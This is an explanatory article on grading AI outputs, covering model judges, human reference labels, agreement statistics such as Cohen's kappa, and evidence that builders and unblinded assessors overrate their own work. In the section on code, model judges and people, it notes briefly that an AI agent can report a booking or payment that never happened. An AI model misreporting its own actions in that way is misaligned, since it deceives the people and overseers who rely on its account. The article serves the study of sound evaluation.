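# Independent Grading of AI Outputs: Separate Evaluators, Model Judges and Human Checks

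## What it means to grade an AI output

Grading an AI output means deciding whether something an AI system produced, such as an answer, a summary or a web page, is good enough for its purpose. Companies grade outputs before they release a product and while customers use it. Researchers grade them to compare systems, and government institutes to find out what the most advanced models can do. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of outputs the grader accepts.

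A pass rate reflects both the system and the grader. The grader is often the builder, meaning the person, team or AI agent that made the system or output being graded. A separate grader is a person or model that had no part in making it.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an assistant built on a language model to answer customers' questions about refunds. The assistant has answered 2,000 questions, and the shop wants to know what share of the answers is acceptable. It cannot find this out by counting complaints, because a customer who gets a wrong answer in confident, polite prose may never learn that it was wrong.

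### Outputs without an answer key

Some outputs are easy to grade because only one answer is correct. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 15 and 20, it must return 5.

A question about a refund has no answer key. If a customer writes that a jacket arrived with a torn lining and that they have thrown away the box, a good reply might say yes and explain the return label, ask for a photograph first, or consist of two sentences and a link. Huyen points out that nobody can list every correct response to such open-ended tasks in advance. Measuring how closely the assistant's wording matches one ideal reply, as the text-similarity checks in OpenAI's *Graders* do, doesn't help much either, because a wrong reply can have nearly the same wording as a correct one, as in "You can return the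 jacket without its box" and "You cannot return the jacket without its box".

Summaries and web pages can also be hard to grade. Anyone can reject gibberish, but a grader may have to read a whole book to check a fluent summary of it. Software can confirm that a web page loads and that its links work, but someone has to look at the page to judge whether a visitor will find the opening hours. The standard also depends on the output's purpose. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards of comprehensiveness.

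Instead of an answer key, graders use a rubric, which is a set of written criteria that an output must meet. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the ten governments and public bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit requirements, written with help from domain experts. Two levels are enough for the shop. An answer passes if it applies the refund policy correctly to the customer's case, promises nothing that the shop does not offer, and tells the customer what to do next, and it fails otherwise.

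A rubric reduces the need for judgment but doesn't eliminate it. Someone still has to decide whether a bare link counts as telling the customer what to do next. Anthropic suggests that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict. Using a familiar term doesn't guarantee that they will. Huyen compared three software tools that score "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer sticks to its source material, and found that each had different instructions and a different scale: 1 to 5, 0 or 1, and yes or no.

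### Code, model judges and people

The grader can be code, a language model or a person. Anthropic's guide illustrates how they divide the work with a case similar to the shop's, in which an AI agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether the refund went through and whether the amount stayed within the limit. It looks these up in the system's records rather than relying on the agent's account, because an agent can report a booking or a payment that never happened.

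Grading with code is fast, cheap and consistent, but rigid. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first took CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI can reproduce published research results, it scored 42%. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grading code marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, the score rose to 95%, but the team had also given the model a less restrictive setup, so the grading errors do not account for the whole increase.

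Most code can't check whether the agent explained the outcome clearly or based its reply on the actual policy. For this, Anthropic's example uses a model judge, a language model that receives the rubric and the output and returns a verdict. This practice is often called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the American research institute RAND, found that in several cases a model judge with a single plain rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. RAND also reports that existing judge methods diverge from expert judgment, particularly in specialised scientific fields and where safety is at stake. Model judges also have biases, such as a tendency to favour the first of two answers.

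Human judgment is still the usual standard for testing other graders. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* rates it as the highest in quality, but slow, expensive and prone to disagreement among experts. A human verdict used to test a model judge is called the human reference label, and it can be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%, a difference due solely to how the right answer was defined.

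Anthropic advises using code where possible, a model where code falls short, and people sparingly, to confirm that the automatic grades are sound. That order makes sense on cost, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a team that automates its grading may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For example, the shop could have code confirm that every answer contains a link to the returns form, but it would learn almost nothing from a 100% pass rate about whether customers got the right answer.

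### Measuring the grader

Before the shop relies on a model judge, it needs to know how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose a person and a model judge each grade the same 200 answers, with these invented results:

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 152 | 24 | 176 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two give the same verdict on 168 answers, so their raw agreement is 84%. Most people would take that for a good judge.

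If we treat the person's verdicts as correct, the 24 bad answers that the judge passed are false passes, and the 8 good answers that it failed are false fails. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a grader passes, here 152 of 160, or 95%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 16 of 40, or 40%, so the judge misses most of the bad answers. Because false passes outnumber false fails, the judge overstates the assistant's pass rate, giving 88% where the person gives 80%. At the same rates over all 2,000 answers, the judge would pass 1,760 and the person would pass 1,600.

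Raw agreement hides this because most of the answers are good. A useless judge that passed everything would still agree with the person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck. It takes the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, *p*ₑ, then divides by the largest value that this difference could have:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If the two graders' verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an answer 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4% of the time, so *p*ₑ is their sum, 0.728. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The statistician Martin Bland reproduces guidelines in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* that place 0.41 at the bottom of the "moderate" band, but he cautions that such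 bands are only a guide and that what counts as good agreement depends on what the grades are for.

Real judges show a similar gap. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot replies for which human experts had recorded a preference. The judges matched the human choice 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties may also contribute, since the raw figures leave out pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to count them. On RewardBench, where one reply in each pair is better by design, the same judges' raw agreement exceeded kappa by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 39 on MT-Bench.

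Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. If the shop improves its assistant until 95% of the answers are good, and the judge keeps its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 40%, raw agreement rises to 92% but kappa falls to 0.30, although the judge has not changed. Bland notes that when one category is rare, kappa will almost always be small unless agreement is perfect. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study in which nearly all verdicts on some questions were the same, reports raw agreement beside the corrected measures. Kappa also does not distinguish a lenient judge from a harsh one. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to the shop, which wants a pass rate.

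### Why the builder usually does the grading

The shop could have a person grade every answer instead of using a model judge. At three minutes an answer, 2,000 answers take 100 hours, and the work must be repeated whenever the shop changes the assistant's instructions or the model behind it. Grading answers about a refund policy requires no rare expertise, but grading medical answers can. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to choose which outputs people should label, puts the cost of an expert oncologist's grading at up to $500 an hour, so 100 hours could cost $50,000.

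A small team facing such a bill turns to the builder, who already has the records open and knows the refund policy. The builder reads a few dozen answers and finds them fine, and the team moves on. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who develop products on top of language models. Twelve of them described starting with informal "vibe checks", in which a developer or designer tries the system and forms an impression. One participant considered this the most important evaluation.

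The researchers defend the practice as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems, and it can help builders discover what to look for. One interviewee worked back from likes and dislikes to explicit criteria, which is a sensible way to begin a rubric. But an impression is a poor substitute for a measurement, and the builder's impression may be more or less favorable than the user's. Another interviewee, who worked on voice systems for cars, recalled a test in which the software did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the software had done exactly what was asked.

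It is less clear how often the builder's verdict is final. Of the 19, 17 also collected feedback from users and 15 consulted experts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed teams with AI agents in real use or in pilots. Of the 31 that answered the question on evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checks and 52% on model judges, including 39% that used both. The survey's "human" category covers experts, operators and end users, and does not count builders separately. The case that builders do much of the grading therefore rests more on cost, convenience and interviews about how teams begin than on any count.

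The shop can assign the grading to people who did not build the assistant without requiring them to read every answer. Two model judges first grade all 2,000 answers using the same rubric. When their verdicts differ, a person reads the answer and decides. When the verdicts match, the shop accepts them for the time being, but people also grade a random sample of these answers, because both judges can make the same mistake (a shared error), which reviewing only the disagreements would never uncover. People grade the sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, a precaution called blinding. If the judges disagree on 300 answers and the shop samples 200 of the other 1,700, people read 500 answers in 25 hours.

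Some companies already do something similar. In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, teams had a model judge score its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence cases to experts and randomly sampled the high-confidence ones. This method needs only one judge, but it relies on that judge's estimate of its own reliability. The shop pays to have every answer graded a second time, which lets it spot doubtful cases without relying on either judge's assessment of itself.

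## Why builders see what they intended

A builder who reads an output already knows what it should mean. Suppose a shop refunds only unopened goods, within 30 days, and the builder has written that rule into the assistant's instructions. A customer who has opened a new speaker asks about returning it, and the assistant replies, "You can return it within 30 days".

The builder reads this and recalls the policy, including the condition about unopened goods, which seems to go without saying. The builder therefore compares the reply plus that condition with the policy, finds that they match, and passes the answer. The customer, who has never seen the instructions, takes the reply as a yes. They post the speaker, and the shop refuses the refund.

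The rubric does not prevent this false pass. It requires an answer to apply the refund policy correctly to the customer's case, and the builder sincerely believes that this answer does. Reading more carefully may not help either, because the condition is missing from the text.

Knowing the intention is only one possible cause of a wrong verdict. The builder may also expect the assistant to do well, having seen it do well before, or may have a bonus that depends on the pass rate. These causes need different remedies. A colleague from another department who has never read the instructions won't fill in the missing condition, but may share the bonus. An outsider with no bonus may still expect the assistant to do well after hearing a sales pitch.

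Most of the evidence comes from people who were talking, writing or proofreading. Few experiments have tested the builders of AI systems directly, which means much of the case against letting them grade their own work is inference.

### Speakers, listeners and overhearers

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, then a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs for listeners to name. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but they named only 3 out of 120. Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) discuss the result alongside other evidence that both speakers and listeners are overconfident about communication. Tappers can hear the tune in their heads, while listeners hear only knocking. But tappers also produce the taps, so their overestimate could come from doing that or from knowing the song.

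Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had 40 speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud, each trying to convey one meaning to a listener. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid reading the listener's face and judged whether the listener had understood. The speakers knew that every sentence was ambiguous. The Chicago Maroon, a University of Chicago newspaper, reported that they still thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, while listeners understood 61% of the time.

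The gap of 11 percentage points understates how badly speakers detected their failures. They took 46% of the misunderstandings for successes, but only 12% of the successes for misunderstandings. Both the Chicago Maroon and Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describe the 46% differently, as the share of apparent successes that were really failures. The published percentages don't add up on that reading. On the other reading they do, and 100 sentences divide like this:

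| | Listener understood | Listener misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker thought the listener understood | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Speaker thought the listener did not | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

As graders of their own sentences, then, the speakers had a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of only 54%.

Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people. These overhearers knew what each speaker meant and heard the same pauses and stresses, but had not spoken the sentences. They thought listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. They were not overconfident as the speakers had been, which suggests that knowing the intention is not enough to make a message seem clear.

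Keysar concluded that the act of speaking causes the overestimate. Speaking takes mental effort, which may leave less for judging how the words sound to someone else. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they used and assume that listeners will notice them. This would explain why speakers were less overconfident when the ambiguity lay in a single word, such as "letter", where intonation can't indicate which meaning they intend.

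This is encouraging for separate grading. A grader has to know the refund policy to tell whether an answer follows it, and the overhearers' results suggest that a person can know the goal without overrating the attempt.

An experiment by Keysar and Bridget Bly, cited in the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, is less encouraging. They told some people that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and told others it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought a stranger would be more likely to infer the meaning that group had just learned. Nobody in either group had coined the phrase, so just knowing a meaning was enough to distort their judgment.

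The two results may differ because anyone can see two readings of "the man with the gun", whereas the people who learned the idiom had only one meaning in mind. The refund reply is more like the idiom, since nothing in it hints at a missing condition. A separate grader who has just read the policy might read the condition into the reply as readily as the builder did. The shop could guard against this by first showing the reply to someone who has not seen the policy and asking whether a customer may return an opened speaker. If that person says yes, the grader can compare the answer with the policy and fail the reply.

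A builder also differs from Keysar and Henly's speakers because the builder writes the instructions and the model writes the reply. The findings about speakers apply most directly to the instructions. A builder might write "tell customers about the 30-day window" and assume the condition is obviously included. When reading the model's reply, the builder is somewhere between a speaker and an overhearer, a position none of these experiments tested.

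### Why readers do not correct the mistake

Justin Kruger and colleagues found a similar problem with e-mail in 2005. A writer who means to be sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm while typing and assumes that it will come across. But recipients also overestimated how well they had understood, and inside knowledge can't explain their error because they didn't know what the writer intended.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) measured this error in both speakers and listeners. In the study, 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sat back to back with a list of 12 phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question, or it could hint that the other person had been unfaithful. One partner tried to convey one of the meanings by voice alone, and the other tried to identify it. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared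 with 25% for guessing. Speakers thought listeners had succeeded 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had succeeded 85% of the time.

The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese but had the phrases and possible meanings in English. The Americans chose the correct meaning 35% of the time but thought they had done so 65% of the time. The speakers had predicted 50%, which allowed for the language barrier, but not enough.

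Speakers' confidence was a poor guide to which attempts had worked. Among the pairs who shared a language, the average correlation between a speaker's confidence and the listener's accuracy was only 0.23, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If builders are similar, they can't solve the problem by rechecking only the answers they doubt.

In 61% of attempts to communicate between Mandarin speakers, both partners believed the message had been understood, but in about half of those cases they were wrong. The customer with the opened speaker can make the same mistake, so a friendly rating at the end of the chat would be weak evidence that the reply was clear.

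Lau and colleagues think their results apply directly to one-way messages such as e-mails and notes, but are less sure about conversations, in which people can ask what the other person meant. But conversation doesn't always solve the problem. They describe a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns thought the handovers had gone well.

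Earlier research also found that speakers overestimate how well they are understood even more with close friends. If the same is true at work, a teammate who sat through every planning meeting may be a worse substitute for the customer than someone from the warehouse.

### Proofreading one's own text

Writers commonly believe that they can't see their own mistakes. Experiments on proofreading give this belief only mixed support.

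In the early 1990s, two psychologists had people write an essay about student life for 30 minutes and then, after a 20-minute break, look for errors such as "student like" for "student life". People found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. But people who had first read a correct copy of someone else's essay found more errors in it than people who hadn't. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, the researchers concluded that people probably missed errors in their own essays because they were extremely familiar with the text rather than because they had written it.

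In a later experiment, by contrast, writers were better at finding errors in their own texts than in other people's, perhaps because a word they had not chosen stood out. A computer program had created the errors by replacing small words with other real words, which a spell-checker would miss. More recently, researchers tracked people's eye movements while they proofread and found no significant difference between their own writing and someone else's, even after participants had studied their own text until they knew it too well. People who spent longer proofreading found more errors.

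On this evidence, the shop has little reason to stop builders from checking for typing errors. The refund reply is a harder case because it contains no wrong word. A writer who remembers the intended wording may notice a wrong word, but can also mentally fill in a condition missing from the text. Waiting two weeks might make the text less familiar, but the builder would still know the policy.

### Testing what ought to work

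Expecting success can mislead a builder before any grading starts, because it affects which cases they try. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Software testers show it when they choose inputs that a program should handle over inputs that might break it. The shop's builder might ask about an unopened jacket bought last week, get a correct answer and move on. If nobody asks about an opened speaker, even a separate grader never sees the misleading reply. The shop also needs test questions chosen by someone other than the builder or taken from real customers.

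Programmers have long tested their own code, but the evidence from programming is indirect. *Mea culpa* (Zhu and Godfrey, 2021) examined fixes to simple bugs in popular Java projects. The original author of the code made more than half of the fixes. Someone else made the other 44.3%, and those fixes differed in character from the original authors' own. The study doesn't show who noticed the bugs, or how many more a stranger would have found.

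Two experiments tested people's skill at finding bugs more directly. In one from the 1970s, 59 experienced professionals used seven methods to look for errors in a small program. The most effective methods had two people test the program independently and then pool what they found. This suggests that a second tester helps, but the experimenter supplied the program, so the experiment couldn't show whether authors are worse than strangers at finding bugs in their own code. In a more recent experiment, 11 of 23 students were wrong about which of three checking techniques had worked best for them. People can evidently misjudge their own testing even when they didn't write the code.

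More direct evidence on AI builders comes from *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 87 university educators who built 214 chatbots during an online course on using AI. The platform kept each chatbot's instructions and every conversation with it, so the researchers could compare what the builders had tried with what users later did. Builders mostly tested routine use. They repeatedly tested and refined only 30 of the chatbots, or 14%. Once people outside the course had access, 74% of the adversarial uses that appeared were of kinds the builders had not tested.

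The instructions also focused more on what the chatbots should do than on their limits. The researchers set aside 27 chatbots whose builders had left the starter template unedited. Among the other 187, every set of instructions described something the chatbot should do, but only 71% addressed any limitation, such as keeping to a particular subject or not giving away answers. Some builders also overlooked plain omissions, leaving template blanks unfilled in 13% of all the sets of instructions.

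Expecting success may not be the whole explanation, because these educators were taking an introductory course and may have lacked the time or skill to test more widely. The conversation logs record what they tried but not why. Xiao and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which people without technical training drew broad conclusions from a single successful trial and struggled to anticipate inputs unlike their own. But they did not ask separate testers to try the same chatbots before release, so although the 74% measures what builders missed, we can't tell how much of it others would have caught.

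Expectations can also bias the evaluation itself. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people to reproduce a target image with a chatbot, and to rate their confidence before the task and how well they had done after it. Their evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. The participants were users rather than builders. Builders have usually had more time to form expectations, so the effect could be at least as strong for them, but the experiment did not test that.

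If the shop mixes replies from the old and new versions of the assistant and hides which is which, a grader who expects the new version to be better can't easily favour it. This blinding helps much less when the grader knows what the reply was meant to say, because a builder who doesn't know which version wrote "You can return it within 30 days" still knows about the unopened goods.

### A stake in the result

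A builder may also gain from a high score. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, ran an AI art competition with 432 participants. Some made images with an AI model, some only judged images, and some did both. The ten best submissions won money.

Participants favoured their own images on quality, creativity and effort, though not on the skill involved. The preference was especially strong when they decided who should win the prize money. But they did not put themselves first when asked who should hold hypothetical rights to the images. Creators were even less inclined than the evaluators to call the person using the model an author, so they were not simply claiming credit wherever they could.

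That contrast suggests that money matters, but it does not isolate money as the cause, because questions about prizes and copyright differ in more than what the person stands to gain. The creators also knew what they had been trying to make, and an image may look better to someone who has the intended picture in mind. In a competition, a person can gain by marking rivals down as well as by marking their own work up, but the shop's builder may have no rivals. The study is still one of the more direct tests available because the graders had prompted the AI themselves.

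To reduce a grader's stake, the shop has to change what the grader gains or loses from the verdict. It could assign the grading to someone whose pay and deadlines don't depend on the launch, and it should not pay a contractor more for each answer that passes. Telling the builder to be honest would do little in the speaker case, because the builder who passed that reply was already honest.

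## How far results shift when builders grade their own work

Measuring how much a builder's position changes a score requires someone else to grade the same outputs. Some clinical trials allow this comparison because two people judge each patient, one who knows which treatment the patient received and one who doesn't. Other researchers have checked whether designers of psychological tests report better results than outsiders do, or have compared how computational methods performed in the papers that introduced them with how they performed in later tests by other teams. None of these studies involved a language model, but they suggest how large the effect could be for an AI builder and how much of it might come from something other than biased grading.

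### Two verdicts on the same patient

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment succeeded. An odds ratio divides the odds in the new-treatment group by the odds in the control group, so a ratio below 1 favours the new treatment.

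On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 4% to 57%. Yet in the typical trial, changing the unblinded assessors' verdicts on 3% of patients would have removed the difference.

An invented example shows how so few verdicts can matter. The shop wants to know whether a new version of its assistant is better than the old one. A blinded grader reads 100 answers from each version and fails 20 from each. The builder gives the same verdicts on all but six of the new version's answers, which the blinded grader failed and the builder passes.

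| | Old version fails | New version fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded grader | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Builder | 20 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.65 |

The builder and the blinded grader agree on 194 of 200 answers, or 97%, but the builder finds that failures fell by 30% and the blinded grader finds no improvement. All six disagreements favour the same version, and there are so few failures that six verdicts make a large difference. With only 100 answers from each version, a cautious reader might attribute the gap to luck. If the shop graded 1,000 from each and the rates held, the builder would count 200 failures against 140. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand tests, so the larger sample would make the builder's mistaken finding look reliable.

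In the 12 trials with suitable records, real assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients, so they disagreed about far more than 3%. Most of the disagreements cancelled out, and the 3% reflects the imbalance that remained.

The unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups, though more so towards the new treatment. They recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the groups that received the new treatment. Leniency towards both groups partly cancels out when the groups are compared, but nothing offsets it in a single pass rate. Overall, the unblinded assessors recorded 26% fewer failures. If 400 of the shop's 2,000 answers are bad and the builder undercounts failures by the same proportion, the builder will report 296 failures and a pass rate of 85% instead of 80%.

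Trials that score patients on a scale show a similar bias. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68% across 16 trials, though the interval ran from 14% to 230%. A later update covered both kinds of outcome and identified 66 trials, 43 of which had the data for its main analysis. It estimated that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 29% on average, with an interval from 8% to 45%.

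The assessors sometimes differed in more than blinding. In one trial of a wrinkle treatment, the investigator who had treated the patients examined their faces in person, while three blinded investigators graded photographs. All 21 trials in the 2012 review had at least one possible complication of this sort, although the results did not clearly depend on these complications.

It is also unclear how closely an unblinded assessor resembles a builder. The 2012 review scored each assessor's involvement in the trial as a rough guide to how much they wanted the treatment to work. Neither the review nor the update found a significant link between involvement and the size of the bias. The update did find a larger exaggeration, 43%, in trials with industry funding. A financial stake could explain that, but industry may also fund different kinds of trials.

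The bias varied widely and sometimes worked against the new treatment. In a trial that compared a new pill with an intravenous form of essentially the same drug, unblinded assessors strongly favoured the older, intravenous form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average as a correction factor, so the shop can't just take a third off any improvement its builder reports.

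The shop could instead have the builder and a separate grader mark the same 200 answers. But if they disagreed on 22% of cases, as the medical assessors did, the margin of error on the difference between their pass rates would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the shop could miss a builder who inflated the pass rate by five points. The researchers give a similar warning about trials that blind only a subsample of assessments to check the rest.

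### Why comparisons between trials show less bias

Few trials have two sets of assessors, so researchers more often compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, did this using 142 meta-analyses, each combining several trials of similar treatments. For outcomes that depended on an assessor's judgment, they used 46 meta-analyses containing 397 trials. The unblinded trials' odds ratios were on average 1.01 times those of the blinded trials, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. They found no exaggeration of treatment effects on average, and no increase in exaggeration where the outcome required more judgment.

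Hróbjartsson also co-wrote this study, and the team had not expected the result, though it fits some earlier work. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, also found 1.01 when they pooled four between-trial studies, although those studies mixed outcomes that needed judgment with outcomes that did not. Another review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concluded that unblinded trials may overestimate benefits, but it rated the certainty of the between-trial evidence as low and that of the within-trial evidence as moderate.

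Trials that blind their assessors tend to differ from unblinded trials in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues found that the blinded trials were also more likely to conceal properly which group the next patient would join. Careless methods usually inflate results, so this difference should make unblinded assessment look more biased than it is. Other differences could hide a real bias. Some trials imitate everyday practice by admitting a wide range of patients and doing little to make sure they follow the treatment. These trials may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would offset any inflation by the assessors. The measured difference would also shrink if assessors guessed the treatment or researchers misclassified which trials were blinded.

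Having two people judge the same patient avoids most of these problems, but the few trials that do this may be unusual. The two kinds of evidence also conflict less than their averages suggest. The update on trials with two assessors is consistent with an average exaggeration as small as 8%, and Moustgaard and colleagues' interval extends to 14%, so an average of about 10% would fit both.

An average can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concluded that a lack of blinding can distort results on subjective outcomes, but that the size and direction of the distortion are unpredictable. The shop has less reason to expect its builder's errors to cancel out. It wants to know whether the builder's knowledge changes verdicts on the same answers, which the trials with two assessors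 tested. A builder about to launch a product is also unlikely to be neutral.

### Designers who test their own tools

Designers of assessment tools are closer to an AI builder's position, because they sometimes publish tests of their own work. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) examined nine tools for estimating the risk that people such as prisoners and psychiatric patients will commit violence or other crimes. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1. Studies written or co-written by a tool's designer had a pooled ratio of 6.22, compared with 3.08 for independent studies.

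Accuracy rises more slowly than the ratio. If a tool were equally good at recognising offenders and non-offenders, a ratio of 3.08 would mean that it classified about 64% of people correctly, and a ratio of 6.22 would mean about 71%.

The evidence for the gap is fairly thin. The researchers had 92 independent samples of people but only 12 from designers. The gap was also clear only when they grouped people whom a tool rated as moderate risk with high-risk people, rather than with low-risk people.

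In most samples, the outcome was a charge, arrest or conviction, which a designer hoping for good results can't easily reinterpret. Designers may get better results because they use their tools more skilfully, training the raters well and following the manual. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or consistency between raters explained the gap, but only 37 of the 104 samples were reported to have used trained raters.

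Outsiders may also test a tool on people unlike those it was designed for. When the researchers controlled for age, ethnicity and type of offence, the estimated effect of having a designer as an author did not shrink, but it became too uncertain to be statistically significant.

Selective publication is harder to dismiss, because designers may choose not to publish a poor result. The gap was clear in journal articles but not in theses, government reports and conference papers. Only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals, which is too few to tell whether selection by journals contributed to the gap.

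Researchers have had this kind of dispute even over whether designers favour their own tools. Singh and colleagues recount that one team found such an effect for three tools. Designers of two of those tools then re-analysed the research and reported similar accuracy in studies by designers and studies by others. They had reason to redo the analysis, since the original left out unpublished studies and counted some people more than once, but they gave no statistical test to support their conclusion.

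The gap was wider for the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that screens for depression. *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* (Manea, Boehnke and colleagues, 2017) compared studies by the questionnaire's developers or people connected with them to independent studies. All the studies checked the questionnaire against a structured diagnostic interview. With one scoring method, the diagnostic odds ratio was 64.40 in seven connected studies and 15.05 in 20 independent ones. With another, it was 49.31 in five connected studies and 24.96 in 26 independent ones.

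Nearly all of the difference was in how many depressed people the questionnaire detected. With the first scoring method, it detected 77% of them in the connected studies but 48% in the independent ones. In both groups, it wrongly flagged about 6% of people who were not depressed. A clinic that relied on the developers' figures would expect to miss about a quarter of its depressed patients, but it might miss about half.

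Harder cases could explain some of this. The questionnaire works less well in hospitals, where 65% of the independent studies of the first scoring method took place, compared with 43% of the connected ones. But with the second scoring method, the connected studies took place in hospitals more often than the independent ones and still reported better results.

Some of the independent studies may have been less careful. Among studies that used a translated questionnaire with the first scoring method, all five connected studies had an appropriate translation, but only six of 11 independent studies reported one. The connected studies were also more likely to hold the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire, before a patient's condition had much time to change. The gap persisted among studies in English or with adequate translations, and among studies that used the same interview. The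 connected studies were too few to test for selective publication. Manea and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of the researchers' allegiance.

Patients usually filled in the questionnaire themselves, so the developers had little opportunity to influence individual scores. Even with unbiased grading, a similar gap could arise at the shop if the builder phrases the test questions in ways that the assistant handles better than customers' own wording.

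### Inventors and neutral teams

Research on computational methods comes closest to the way AI developers compare systems. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, studied methods for cleaning raw data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. The inventors of a new method usually test it against older ones, and later papers often repeat the comparison, either to introduce another method or to help users choose.

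New methods should usually be better than old ones, so a high win rate in the inventors' own papers is not suspicious in itself. To allow for real progress, the researchers checked how the same pairs of methods compared when other teams tested them. The newer methods won 18 of 19 comparisons, or 95%, in the papers that introduced them. In later papers by people who had invented neither method, they won 64% of 77 comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. When the researchers counted each test within a paper separately, the figures were 83% and 61%. In 2013, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster had found a similarly high win rate for new methods in a broader survey of statistical and bioinformatic papers.

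These percentages count wins regardless of their size. They also come without a margin of error, because many of the comparisons overlap. The person who extracted the results knew which papers came from inventors and expected inventors to favour their own methods, which could have influenced how that person read unclear graphs. Buchka and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slightly distorted their results.

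Selective publication probably accounts for part of the drop. Inventors may never publish a method that loses to its predecessor in their own tests, so some published methods won by luck. Inventors can also choose the data or metric that favors their method most, or try several variants and report only the best one.

The shop could make the last of these mistakes even if every answer is graded correctly. Suppose the builder tries ten versions of the assistant's instructions, each of which would produce acceptable answers 80% of the time in the long run, and tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 86% on average. If the builder reports only that score, the shop will expect a pass rate about six points higher than customers will get. Testing the winning version on new questions would reveal the problem, but having a separate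 grader mark the same answers again would not.

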